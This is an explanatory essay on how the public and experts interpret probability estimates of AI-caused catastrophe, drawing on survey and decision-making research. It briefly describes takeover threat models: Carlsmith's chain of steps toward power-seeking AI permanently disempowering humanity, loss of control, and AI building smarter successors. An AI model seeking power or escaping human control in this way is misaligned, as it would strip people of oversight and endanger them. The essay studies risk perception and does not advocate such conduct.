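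In practice, a low number usually seems to make people think about the event happening, as "10–33%" did for most readers of the statement about 3 degrees of warming. One reason may be that a phrase like "a 10 percent chance of extinction" mentions only extinction, so listeners have to work out the other 90 percent themselves. What they compare the number with probably matters too. Most people never think about human extinction, so 10 percent is much higher than whatever chance they had been assuming. Someone who has just heard Yudkowsky's 95 percent may find 10 percent reassuring.

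A number also conveys a recommendation less clearly than a phrase does. In an experiment in Collins and Mandel's *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (2019), words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, and numbers did the reverse. The exchange between Hinton and Huang fits this finding. People could tell from Hinton's 10 to 20 percent how large he thought the danger was, but only the comparison with the bus made clear that he thought they should act on it.

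### Percentages and "1 in X"

A probability of 5 percent can also be written as 1 in 20 or 5 in 100. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a review of research on presenting numbers, reports that people generally see a risk as smaller when it is given as a percentage than when it is given as a count of cases, such as 5 people in every 100. Counts are more practical below 1 percent, where percentages need decimals. But in the "1 in X" format, a smaller risk has a larger X, so some readers think 1 in 700 is a greater risk than 1 in 500. Hinton's range of 10 to 20 percent would become "1 in 10 to 1 in 5", with the larger number on the smaller risk. The review suggests giving several formats together, as in "a 5 percent chance, which means 5 out of every 100".

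These effects on readers are modest, but the format can matter far more when people have to come up with a probability themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament that compared superforecasters with domain experts, also surveyed 912 college graduates, who answered in percentages. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent, close to the domain experts' 6 percent and well above the superforecasters' 1 percent. For extinction caused by AI, the graduates' median was 2 percent, between the superforecasters' 0.38 percent and the domain experts' 3 percent.

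The institute then asked people from the same sample a different question. It first showed them ten events with known chances. For example, a coin lands tails 1 time in 2, a person has a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and a random newborn has a 1 in 10 million chance of becoming president of the United States. Participants then filled in the X in a "1 in X" chance of each catastrophe.

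| Median answer from the public | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Taken literally, the second set of answers makes human extinction this century less likely than a random newborn becoming president. Few people who had thought about nuclear war or engineered diseases would defend that. But the first set doesn't look like a considered belief either, since people from the same sample abandoned 5 percent so readily. Most of them probably had no particular figure in mind and looked for an answer that meant "possible but very unlikely" on the scale they were given. People are used to percentages between about 5 and 95, and 1 or 2 percent already looks tiny to them, but when they have lightning and the presidency for comparison,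 a tiny chance means one in many millions.

The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so its results can't show how much each contributed. An experiment could separate them by showing some people the lightning figure as 0.0003 percent and asking for a percentage, and showing others examples no rarer than a roll of a die and asking for a "1 in X" answer. The effect on readers described in the review may explain part of the gap. If 1 in 1,000 sounds more dangerous than 0.1 percent, someone who wants to express a negligible risk as "1 in X" has to choose a larger X. But that could hardly account for a factor of 750,000, and the examples seem more likely to explain most of it.

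Morris (2023), *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, lists better ways of eliciting very small probabilities among the institute's priorities. According to the post, people mostly treat such chances as zero but overweight them when asked to think about them. Morris describes plans to test whether forecasters can reliably tell 0.001 percent from 0.000001 percent, and to give them comparison values, such as the chance of being struck by lightning, and ask whether the risk is higher or lower.

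The follow-up left out the experts and superforecasters, so the public's answers don't show that experts' estimates are equally unstable. Many of the experts had thought about the subject for years and already had a figure, and superforecasters are used to converting between formats. Someone who arrived at 10 percent by weighing arguments would write "1 in 10". But Hinton calls such estimates gut feelings, and a gut feeling that the danger is "small but real" might come out as 10 percent on one scale and 1 in 1,000 on another. Other people's figures can also influence an estimate. The tournament's background material on AI risk listed seven earlier forecasts and survey results, four of them exactly 5 percent.

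Research on weather forecasts is more encouraging about the use of numbers. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes experiments by Joslyn and colleagues in which people made decisions from forecasts. The experiments varied the wording (positive or negative), the format (frequency or probability), the size of the chance (high or low), and how well the presentation fitted the decision. The fit mattered much more than the other three. For example, a forecast of the chance that the wind will stay *below* a limit is a poor fit for someone deciding whether to warn of winds above it. In other experiments, people made better weather decisions and trusted the forecast more when they had well-calibrated probabilities.

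The extinction survey lacked almost all the conditions in those experiments that would help people use numbers sensibly. The college graduates had no decision to make, no earlier cases to learn from and no way to find out whether they were right. Most people who read about p(doom) in the news are in the same situation.

### Splitting a risk into causes or steps

A forecaster might explain where a 10 percent estimate comes from so that listeners take it seriously, but some ways of explaining it can make the risk seem smaller.

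An event can seem less likely when people see the probability of each way it could happen, even if they also know the total. Uma Karmarkar and Daniella Kupor call this the unlikelihood effect in *The Unlikelihood Effect: When Knowing More Creates the Perception of Less*. UC San Diego's *The More Specifics People Have on Potential Dangers* describes one experiment, in which 390 people read that everyone had a 58 percent chance of a flea bite that causes a bacterial infection. Compared with people who learned nothing more, those who learned that several types of flea could deliver the bite thought it more likely. Those who saw the probability of a bite from each type thought it less likely, although the stated total was still 58 percent. The researchers found the effect in more than a dozen experiments with over 1,500 participants, and it also appeared with good outcomes, such as winning a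 lottery.

The group that saw the types of flea without numbers behaved as older research would predict. Naming the ways an event can happen brings to mind possibilities that people had overlooked, so the event seems more likely. Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, had already found that this effect can fail to appear even without numbers. In six studies, extra detail often made an event seem less likely, especially when people could easily have thought of the details themselves. A longer description is harder to take in, and people seem to treat the difficulty as a sign that the event is improbable. Numbers may also make the event seem less likely, because each cause has a smaller probability than the total, and a reader who has just seen several small numbers may form an impression close to them.

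An AI forecast that gives each cause its own probability has the same structure as the flea-bite example. Suppose a researcher says that her 10 percent consists of 6 percent for AI systems escaping human control, 3 percent for people using AI to make weapons and 1 percent for a war that AI sets off. She has given more information than Hinton, but if the flea result carries over, her listeners will be less worried than his. If she gave only the total and named the causes, they would probably be more worried than his. The size of either effect for AI is unknown, because the experiments concerned health risks and prizes, and a total of 58 percent is far above the moderate range.

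Other AI forecasts multiply steps instead of adding causes. In a 2021 report the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 as the product of six probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The first factor is the chance that building the relevant kind of AI becomes feasible in time, and later ones include the chances that such systems seek power in harmful ways and that they permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith later raised his total to above 10 percent. Every step in a chain like this has a higher probability than the total, so readers whose estimates are pulled toward the step probabilities would overestimate the risk. Psychologists have long known that people tend to overestimate the chance that every step in a chain will happen. But by Redden and Frederick's account,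 a long list of things that all have to go wrong should make the catastrophe seem less likely, because the story is complicated. The flea experiments can't show which effect would be stronger, because they only tested alternative causes.

The number of steps can also change the forecaster's own estimate. Someone who is unsure about each of six steps and gives each 60 percent gets an overall probability of 4.7 percent. At 70 percent each, the result is 11.8 percent, although few people could say whether their uncertainty about a step was closer to 60 or 70. If the forecaster tells the same story in three steps and again gives each 60 percent, the result is 22 percent. The three broader steps should have lower probabilities because each requires more to happen, but people who are unsure tend to answer near the middle.

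### How the question changes experts' answers

Wording affects even AI researchers' forecasts about AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey that asked AI researchers about future progress in two ways. Some questions fixed a probability and asked for a year, such as the year by which a milestone had a 50 percent chance of happening. Others fixed a number of years and asked for the probability. Consistent answers to the two versions should agree, but they differed for every prediction in the survey, and the researchers who ran it averaged them.

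A similar problem affects survey estimates of catastrophe. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a comparable, lasting loss of human power. The median of the 149 answers was 5 percent. AI Impacts also asked about the same outcome with a specific cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The median of those 162 answers was 10 percent, and 62 of them were 20 percent or higher.

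Those medians are in the wrong order. Any extinction that results from a failure to control advanced AI also results from AI advances, so extinction from loss of control can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. The general question also covers other cases, such as people deliberately using AI to build a weapon that kills everyone, so the answer to it should be higher unless those cases are impossible.

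Different people answered the two questions, so it is possible that no individual researcher made this mistake. The people who saw the question about control might have been more worried about AI. Random assignment makes a large difference between the groups unlikely, but a small one would have been enough. People mostly answer such questions with round numbers, so if 52 percent of one group and 48 percent of the other answered 5 percent or less, the medians could be 5 and 10 percent. In groups of about 150, chance alone easily produces differences of that size. However, the medians were again 5 and 10 percent in the much larger 2023 survey, which makes chance a weaker explanation.

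If the wording is responsible, the most likely reason is that a failure of control is a more convincing story than "AI advances". Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found the same pattern among professional forecasters in 1982, also by giving different versions to different people. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations within a year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that relations would be suspended, and gave the higher probability. The invasion gave a reason for the break and made it easier to imagine. Some AI researchers may also have read the second question as asking how likely extinction is *if* humans cannot control advanced AI. That probability can reasonably be higher than the overall chance of extinction from AI.

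Critics have objected to the wording of these surveys for other reasons. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues that asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI poses an extinction risk. He declined to take part in the 2023 survey, partly because some questions told researchers to assume that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask.

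Van Erven's complaint is reasonable, but specifying a mechanism would not necessarily lower the estimates. The question about losing control was more specific than the general one, yet its median was twice as high. Dietterich also told the magazine that he doubts most respondents analyze the risk carefully before answering. The reversed medians support him, since a careful analysis would not depend on which of the two questions someone got.

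A government weighing a very costly precaution, such as a long halt to AI development, could therefore reach opposite decisions depending on which of the two medians it used.

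## Why a one-in-ten chance is often treated as no chance

People who accept a forecast of 10 percent can still behave as if the chance were zero. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander argued in his Slate Star Codex post *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020) that early news coverage of COVID-19 went wrong in this way. Experiments on gambling, insurance and elections bear on parts of his explanation.

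### The early coverage of COVID-19

In January and February 2020, many journalists played down the new virus. Vox tweeted that it would not be a deadly pandemic, and the Daily Beast called the flu the real threat. People later said that the press and its experts had predicted badly. Alexander thinks this explanation excuses them too easily, because the best forecasters also missed it. On February 20, superforecasters gave only a 3 percent chance that there would be at least 200,000 cases a month later, and there were. The stock market had reached a record high eight days earlier.

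He thinks journalists could have done much better, without predicting any better, by asking the experts how sure they were. Wuhan was already under lockdown, and he doubts that anyone could have defended putting the chance of a disaster elsewhere below 10 percent. He says the headline should have been a 10 percent chance of a pandemic that would devastate the global economy and kill hundreds of thousands of people. Preparing in February would have cost little compared with the possible loss, so a 10 percent chance was far more than enough to justify it.

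Alexander's model of good coverage is the journalist Kelsey Piper's article of February 6, 2020. She wrote that the virus "likely won't be a nightmare pandemic, but that scenario is still in play", and urged readers to stock up on food and supplies. Her sentence was wrong as a prediction, but her advice was right. Alexander also praises the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who called for preparation that same month. In 2014 she had given a similar warning about Ebola, quoting an official projection of a million cases, but there were about 30,000. Alexander doesn't count that as a failed prediction, because she was warning that the outbreak might become a disaster.

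Alexander had seen people with similar beliefs act differently years before, when he surveyed users of an online forum about probabilistic reasoning. Many regular users had signed up for cryonics, which means paying to have one's brain frozen after death in case a future civilization can revive it. They, as a group, put the chance that this would work at 12 percent, while a control group with no interest in cryonics put it at 15 percent. Alexander thinks the control group reasoned that cryonics probably wouldn't work, because 15 percent is less than half, and so saw no point in signing up, while the regular users thought a 12 percent chance of eternal life was well worth the price.

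His third example is the 2016 US presidential election. The forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 29 percent chance of winning just before the vote. According to Alexander, most people took this to mean that Trump probably wouldn't win, and were shocked when he did.

### Problems with the examples

None of these cases shows directly that someone believed in a moderate probability and then ignored it. For COVID, Alexander infers the 10 percent from what he thinks a reasonable person would have said. The journalists gave no numbers, and a flat "No" fits a belief of 0.1 percent at least as well as one of 10 percent. The superforecasters' 3 percent was for a particular number of cases by a particular date, so they may have thought a serious pandemic more likely than that. Still, their forecast shows that careful people could be well below 10 percent on a closely related question. Even a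 3 percent chance might have justified the precautions, so Alexander could be right that people should have acted even if he is wrong about why they didn't.

A British science journalist applied the argument to his own work in an April 2020 article for UnHerd. His first piece on the virus, in January, was headlined "China's coronavirus will not be the next Black Death". He asked whether he had believed then that there was a real chance of what followed and, if so, why he hadn't told people to stock up on protective equipment. Part of his answer was that vague wording had let him avoid committing to a probability. He also pointed out that a journalist who keeps warning about 10 percent risks will look stupid nine times out of ten, even if the odds are right. Someone who stays quiet for that reason may have judged the danger correctly but chosen to protect her reputation.

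The cryonics groups differed in more than their reasoning. One group had no interest in cryonics, so we learn nothing new from their failure to sign up. Many people would hate to wake up centuries from now without anyone they know, and they should refuse whether the chance of success is 15 percent or 90 percent. The 12 percent figure for frequent users also combines people who had signed up with people who hadn't, and those who had paid may have been more optimistic. The control group may not have had a settled belief either. College graduates gave human extinction a 5 percent chance in one format and a 1 in 15 million chance in another, and people with no interest in cryonics probably had no firmer figure in mind. Alexander says that both cryonics estimates may be much too high.

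People who gave Trump a 29 percent chance were correct to think he would probably lose. Many of those who were shocked when he won may also have had a lower figure in mind. Silver's site, FiveThirtyEight, gave Hillary Clinton a 71.4 percent chance in its final forecast, but the New York Times gave her 85 percent, according to iMediaEthics. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) notes that the 2016 forecasts for Clinton went as high as 99 percent.

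### Four reasons to do nothing

A person who hears "10 percent" and does nothing may be rounding any chance below half down to "it won't happen". Or she may treat every risk below some personal threshold as zero. Unlike the probability at which a precaution becomes worthwhile, this threshold doesn't depend on what the precaution costs or how bad the loss would be. She may also distrust the source and think the real chance is much lower. Or she may believe the 10 percent but see nothing useful to do about it.

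A few questions would help distinguish these reasons for ignoring a 10 percent forecast. Asked for their own estimate, people who distrust the forecast will give a number far below 10 percent, while the others may repeat the forecast. If the forecast rises to 40 percent, someone with a personal threshold of 20 percent will start to prepare, but someone who rounds the forecast down to "it won't happen" still won't. Someone who sees nothing useful to do won't prepare at any number, but will accept a cheap and effective precaution at 10 percent if offered one.

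Not all of these reactions are mistakes. It is reasonable to ignore a number from an unreliable source, and there may be no point in worrying about a danger one can't affect. Rounding a one-in-ten chance down to zero, or dismissing every risk below a fixed personal threshold, is harder to defend because both ignore how bad the outcome would be.

Alexander also describes the habit of treating an idea as false until someone proves it, which resembles using a very high threshold. For years, the US Centers for Disease Control had advised the public against wearing masks during outbreaks, because no rigorous trials had shown that they helped. Alexander would have put the chance that masks worked at about 80 percent, which he thought was high enough to justify something so cheap. Rounding at 50 percent can't explain the official advice, since 80 percent would round to "yes".

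### Rounding to yes or no

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the forecasting tournaments that identified the superforecasters. In a 2015 seminar, published as *Edge Master Class 2015*, he said that people in high-stakes policy debates sometimes act as if there were only three levels of probability: things that will happen, "maybe", and things that won't. Brogan (2022), in *Wrong-Side-of-Maybe Fallacy, Load Theory, Luxury Beliefs, & More*, credits Tetlock with identifying a related error, the wrong-side-of-maybe fallacy, in which people judge a forecast right or wrong by which side of 50 percent it was on. For example, if a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain and the day stays dry, they say she was wrong.

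After the 2016 election, for example, Quanta Magazine's *Why (Almost) Everyone Was Wrong* (2016) declared that only one person, Trump, had forecast the result correctly. It acknowledged that the models had given him a chance, but still counted them as wrong. *Not all forecasters got it wrong* (Irizarry, 2016) compared Silver's forecasts for the most competitive states with the results, taking the stated uncertainty into account, and concluded that statistically Silver had got it right.

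The fallacy concerns how people judge forecasts after the event, but the same habit beforehand would lead them to read a 10 percent chance as "no". Experience does little to correct this habit because, if the forecasts are well calibrated, a person who hears "10 percent" and concludes "it won't happen" will be right nine times out of ten.

People sometimes round a probability to "maybe" rather than to yes or no. Tetlock describes how, in early 2011, President Barack Obama's advisers estimated the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Pakistan. Their answers ran from about 35 to 95 percent, with a median of about 75. Obama said it seemed like a coin flip. Tetlock thinks that if friends had given him the same range of odds on a basketball game, he would have called it three to one. If so, Obama could handle intermediate probabilities but thought they didn't belong in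 a question about national security. Someone who rounds a one-in-ten forecast of AI catastrophe to "maybe" in this way will think catastrophe more likely than the forecaster does.

People are also less inclined to round a chance down to zero when the stakes are high. UnHerd gives the example of Russian roulette, which almost everyone refuses to play although the chance of dying on a turn is only about 17 percent, which is within the range Hinton gives for human extinction from AI. By contrast, when Gigerenzer and colleagues asked how likely rain would have to be before people took an umbrella, the average answer was slightly above 50 percent. That may be rounding, but it could also be a sensible response to a small nuisance. Russian roulette also differs from the AI forecast because nobody disputes the odds and people lose nothing by refusing to play.

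### How people read election forecasts

Westwood and colleagues tested how people interpret election probabilities with 4,151 members of a national survey panel. Participants read about a hypothetical Senate race between a candidate who shared most of their views and one who didn't. Some saw the like-minded candidate's expected vote share, from 45 to 55 percent. Others saw the equivalent chance of winning, from 13 to 87 percent, and a third group saw both. The range for chances of winning is much wider because a small but reliable lead makes victory very likely.

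Participants who read that the candidate had an 87 percent chance then gave their own estimates, which averaged 69.9 percent. If most of them had rounded to a yes or no, the average would have been close to 100. Answers in the other conditions also tended toward 50 percent, so the overall pattern is the opposite of the one Alexander describes. Some participants may still have rounded, since a few answers of 100 could have offset others of 50 in the average.

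Other answers in the same experiment look more like overconfidence. People who saw an 87 percent chance of winning expected the candidate to get 64.6 percent of the vote, which would be a landslide, while people who saw the equivalent vote share of 55 percent expected 56.5 percent. The first group was also more certain about who would win. So people can give a cautious probability and still expect a decisive result.

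One reason is that some people confused a candidate's chance of winning with the candidate's share of the vote. Among participants who saw only the chance of winning, 8.6 percent gave a vote share within one point of it. A candidate with a 29 percent chance could easily win, but a voter who mistook that figure for a vote share in a two-person race would expect the candidate to lose badly. A voter who made this mistake in 2016 would have had good reason to be shocked by the result, even without rounding the chance down to zero.

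Distrust could also explain why the estimates moved toward 50 percent. Westwood and colleagues point out that participants had good reasons to doubt such forecasts. The true error in polls is often about twice the reported sampling error, much can change before election day, and many people remembered the confident forecasts of a Clinton victory. But a listener who thinks forecasters are generally overconfident should adjust a 10 percent estimate upward.

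Distrust makes the number smaller only if the listener already had a much lower estimate or thinks the forecaster exaggerates. Even then, moderate distrust isn't enough to make the risk negligible. Suppose a listener put the chance of human extinction from AI at 0.1 percent before she heard Hinton's 10 percent, and she gives his estimate one-fifth of the weight and her own four-fifths. Her new estimate is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.1, or about 2.1 percent, which is 21 times her original estimate. To stay below 0.2 percent, she would have to give Hinton's estimate a weight of no more than about 1 percent. Huang may well give it that little weight, since he says that all of Hinton's predictions have been wrong.

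### What prospect theory predicts

Psychology's best-known theory of risky choice predicts that people will overreact to a 10 percent chance of a loss. Prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman developed, describes how people choose between options when they know the odds. According to the theory, people don't multiply the value of each outcome by its probability *p*. They multiply it by a decision weight, *w*(*p*), which measures how much the outcome counts in their choice. For losses, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) used the formula

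*w*(*p*) = *p*^δ / (*p*^δ + (1 − *p*)^δ)^(1/δ)

and their median estimate of δ was 0.69. For a 10 percent chance, 0.1^0.69 is about 0.204 and 0.9^0.69 is about 0.930. These add up to 1.134, and raising that to the power 1/0.69 gives 1.20. The decision weight is therefore 0.204/1.20, or about 0.17, so a 10 percent chance of a loss counts as much as 17 percent would if people used probabilities as they stand.

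| Stated chance of a loss | Decision weight |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 |
| 5% | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.17 |
| 20% | 0.26 |
| 30% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.45 |
| 90% | 0.77 |

The formula overweights every probability in the moderate range, though only slightly at 30 percent. It also shrinks the differences between them. A 30 percent forecast is six times as high as a 5 percent forecast, but its decision weight is only about three times as large.

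Tversky and Kahneman fitted the formula to the choices of 25 graduate students, who compared gambles with sure gains or losses. To the median student, a 10 percent chance of losing $200 was as bad as losing $23 for certain, although the expected loss was only $20. A 10 percent chance of losing $50 was as bad as a certain loss of $8, although the expected loss was $5. When the chance of a loss was 10 percent or less, 80 percent of the students' choices were risk-averse.

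The theory does allow for people ignoring some risks. Tversky and Kahneman say that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them altogether, and that the weighting function is not well-behaved near zero. *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2009) shows that standard weighting functions imply people would fully insure against sufficiently improbable losses even at unfair prices, which they don't do. But Tversky and Kahneman report that their formula fits well for chances between 5 and 95 percent, so this problem near zero doesn't explain why anyone would ignore a 10 percent chance.

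The students chose among sums of up to $400, far lower stakes than the end of civilization, and the task made them attend to the probability each time. Still, the theory predicts that if people accept a 10 percent forecast as accurate and can pay to avoid the loss, they will pay more than the expected loss. Something else must therefore explain why people ignore such a forecast.

### Learning the odds from experience

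One possible reason is the way people learn about a risk. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students in Israel choices between gambles. Half read the odds. The other half saw two buttons on a screen, and each press showed an outcome drawn at random from that button's gamble. They could press as often as they liked before making one choice for real money.

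In one problem, students chose between losing 3 points for certain and a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who read the odds, 64 percent took the sure loss, as prospect theory would predict, compared with only 28 percent of those who had learned by pressing the buttons. Each group had just 25 students, but the other five problems also showed the differences we would expect if people underweight rare events, and four of those differences were statistically significant.

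Part of the explanation is that many students never saw the rare event. They typically pressed each button about seven times, and the chance of never seeing a 10 percent event in seven tries is 0.9^7, or 48 percent. In the problem above, 12 of the 25 students saw the large loss less often than expected, and all 12 chose the gamble. Of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected, only six did. Recent outcomes also had more influence than earlier ones, which matters because even people who have experienced a rare event have usually not experienced it recently. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75 percent of the final choices, compared with 59 percent for the first half.

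In 2006 Fox and Hadar suggested that this underweighting of rare events was just sampling error. A student who has never seen the loss doesn't know it exists, so she can hardly be underweighting it. Barron and Ursino (2013) argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that sampling error isn't the whole explanation, because even people who know the odds become less cautious with experience. Given a choice between a sure loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20, they tend to prefer the sure loss at first but come to prefer the gamble after a few rounds with feedback.

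Someone who hears a forecast of a 10 percent chance that AI will destroy civilization has a description of the risk, but her experience consists entirely of years in which it didn't happen. No one could have lived through human extinction. Journalists writing about COVID in February 2020 had lived through SARS, swine flu and Ebola without seeing their own cities shut down. If experience outweighs description here as it does in the experiments, each uneventful year may make people less concerned, even if they remember the forecast and never decide that it was wrong.

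Years without a catastrophe are evidence that catastrophes are rare, so relying on them isn't always a mistake. But most of those years came before advanced AI existed, so they provide little evidence about what it will do.

### Ignoring a risk or overpaying to avoid it

Insurance experiments test this more directly, because participants can pay to remove a risk. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) reports laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. One explanation it considers is that people refuse to protect themselves when the probability is below some threshold. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, suggest that sensible people might have such a threshold because it takes effort to find out how likely a rare event is, and many may decide that the effort isn't worthwhile.

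*Insurance Decisions for Low-Probability Losses* (Laury, McInnes and Swarthout, 2008) reports later experiments designed to remove the flaws of earlier studies, with the expected loss held constant. Participants bought more insurance against the less likely losses, which is hard to reconcile with a simple threshold below which people ignore a risk.

*Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, 1993) reports that people may either dismiss an unlikely loss or worry about it a great deal. Participants bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss, with chances ranging from 1 to 90 percent. Average bids were close to the expected loss except when the chance was 1 percent. The expected loss was then 4 cents, but some people bid nothing and others bid much more than 4 cents, so almost nobody bid close to the average. When the researchers raised the loss to $40 and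 kept the chance at 1 percent, a similar split persisted through 50 rounds.

*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, a later experiment with much more money at stake, found the same division for very small chances. Many participants would pay nothing, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probability was vague, fewer people refused to pay, and the rest offered more. Estimates of AI risk are also vague, so this result suggests that vagueness alone may not lead people to ignore them.

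However, the split may have little to do with forecasts of 10 percent, because McClelland and colleagues found it at 1 percent. At higher chances, bids averaged about what the insurance was worth. In *The impact of regret and worry on the threshold level of concern*, Robinson and Botzen (2018) measured personal thresholds directly and found that most were far below 10 percent. They asked 1,041 Dutch homeowners to imagine owning a house that a flood could damage by €60,000, with no government compensation. The homeowners said how much they would pay for insurance as the yearly chance of a flood rose from 1 in 10,000 to 95 percent.

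Of the 982 people who were willing to pay at some probability of flooding, 79.7 percent offered something even at 1 in 10,000, and only 13 still offered nothing at 5 percent. The researchers excluded another 59 people who never offered anything, even at 95 percent. Including them raises the share who refused at 5 percent to about 7 percent. Few people therefore seem to have a personal threshold above 10 percent, at least for floods.

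These results may overstate people's willingness to protect themselves. The task showed every participant a price list, and at most one participant's decision would have real financial consequences. The offers were also inconsistent, with 46 percent of people offering more at least once to insure against a less likely flood than against a more likely one. People who worried about floods, or who expected to regret going without insurance, tended to have lower thresholds, but these feelings accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation between people.

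A personal threshold could still lead people to ignore the risk from AI if they think about one year at a time. A 10 percent chance over a decade is about 1 percent a year, and McClelland and colleagues found that some people ignored a risk of that size. Robinson and Botzen cite research in which people rated a flood risk as higher when it was described as a 33 percent chance over 40 years than when it was described as the equivalent 1 percent a year. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, think that giving the chance over a longer period could lead more people to protect themselves, but say it is an open question whether the effect lasts.

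### When acting seems pointless

Someone who hears about a risk from AI is more like a voter than a buyer of flood insurance, because one person's action rarely changes the result, whereas insurance protects whoever buys it. In a standard model of turnout, a person votes if *P* × *B* + *D* is greater than *C*, where *P* is the perceived chance of casting the deciding vote, *B* is the benefit of winning, *D* is the satisfaction of doing one's duty, and *C* is the time and effort voting takes. A forecast of a lopsided result can keep people at home by lowering *P*, even if they care just as much about who wins.

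Westwood and colleagues tested how forecasts affect voting with a game in which 1,171 people played five rounds each. Players started with $15 and joined one of two teams. They then saw a forecast and decided whether to pay $1 to vote for their team. They gained $2 if it won and lost $2 if it lost. Compared with even odds, a 70 percent chance for one team reduced voting by 3.4 percentage points, and a 90 percent chance reduced it by 6.9 points. Whether a player's team was ahead or behind made no detectable difference.

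A player on a team with a 10 percent chance might not have voted because she treated the chance as zero, or because she thought her vote wouldn't matter. The size of the effect is evidence against widespread rounding. If most players had treated a 90 percent chance as certain, voting would probably have fallen by much more than 7 points, although some people would have voted anyway out of duty or habit. Players also had a good grasp of the numbers, since fewer than 200 of them ever made a mistake when reporting the probability they had seen after each round.

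Most people who hear about AI risk are in a weaker position than these players. They can vote, donate or write to a politician, but one person's actions will barely change the chance of a catastrophe, and the less a precaution helps, the higher the action threshold. Someone who accepts the 10 percent estimate and takes no action may therefore be making a reasonable decision. A government has less excuse for inaction, because it can fund research, set rules and negotiate with other countries.

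### Which explanation each study supports

| Evidence | Explanation it supports | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex: COVID coverage and cryonics | Rounding, weakly | Journalists' beliefs unknown; the cryonics groups differed in other ways |
| Tetlock: the bin Laden estimates | Rounding, but to "maybe" | A single anecdote |
| Westwood and colleagues: survey | Distrust, and confusing a chance with a vote share | Both can also raise a low probability |
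| Westwood and colleagues: voting game | No useful action | Rounding could explain some of the effect |
| Tversky and Kahneman | None, since they found overweighting | Small sums of money, 25 students |
| Hertwig and colleagues | None of the four directly; experience outweighs rare events | Some students never saw the loss |
| McClelland and colleagues | A personal threshold for some people | The split appeared only at 1 percent |
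| Robinson and Botzen | A personal threshold, usually far below 10 percent | Mostly hypothetical payments |
| Laury and colleagues | Evidence against a simple threshold | A laboratory experiment |

In the insurance experiments, the experimenters set the odds, so participants had no reason to doubt them, and they could buy protection on the spot. Few people seem to ignore a chance of around 10 percent under those conditions. But other experts dispute an AI researcher's estimate, and people who hear it can't buy insurance against the catastrophe. If they ignore the estimate, distrust and the lack of anything useful to do are more likely explanations than a personal threshold below which they treat any chance as zero. Rounding down to zero is most plausible for people who, like Huang, only want to know whether the catastrophe will happen.

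## When a one-in-ten chance causes alarm

For years, estimates like Hinton's got little attention outside the field. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher gave a similar estimate, and politicians in Britain and the United States responded within days.

### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on training AI models for three years, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, he thought that OpenAI's staff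 hadn't grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had but felt they must build superintelligence before less responsible rivals did.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act on the goals people intend), agreed with Coxon the same night. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes a colleague, Samuel Marks, who wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could come in the next few years. Marks added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

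In the same exchange, Hubinger wrote that "the risk from present models is low", the radio station Gaydio reported. He was worried about AI using its abilities to build a smarter version of itself, which he said was happening faster than expected. His 10 percent is therefore mostly a forecast about systems that don't exist yet, and it would be a mistake to spread it evenly over the ten years. Anthropic's safety report from August had found a low risk that highly capable AI would carry out research by itself with catastrophic results, although the company was less confident than before. The report's "low" and Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" are compatible if the report assessed existing models.

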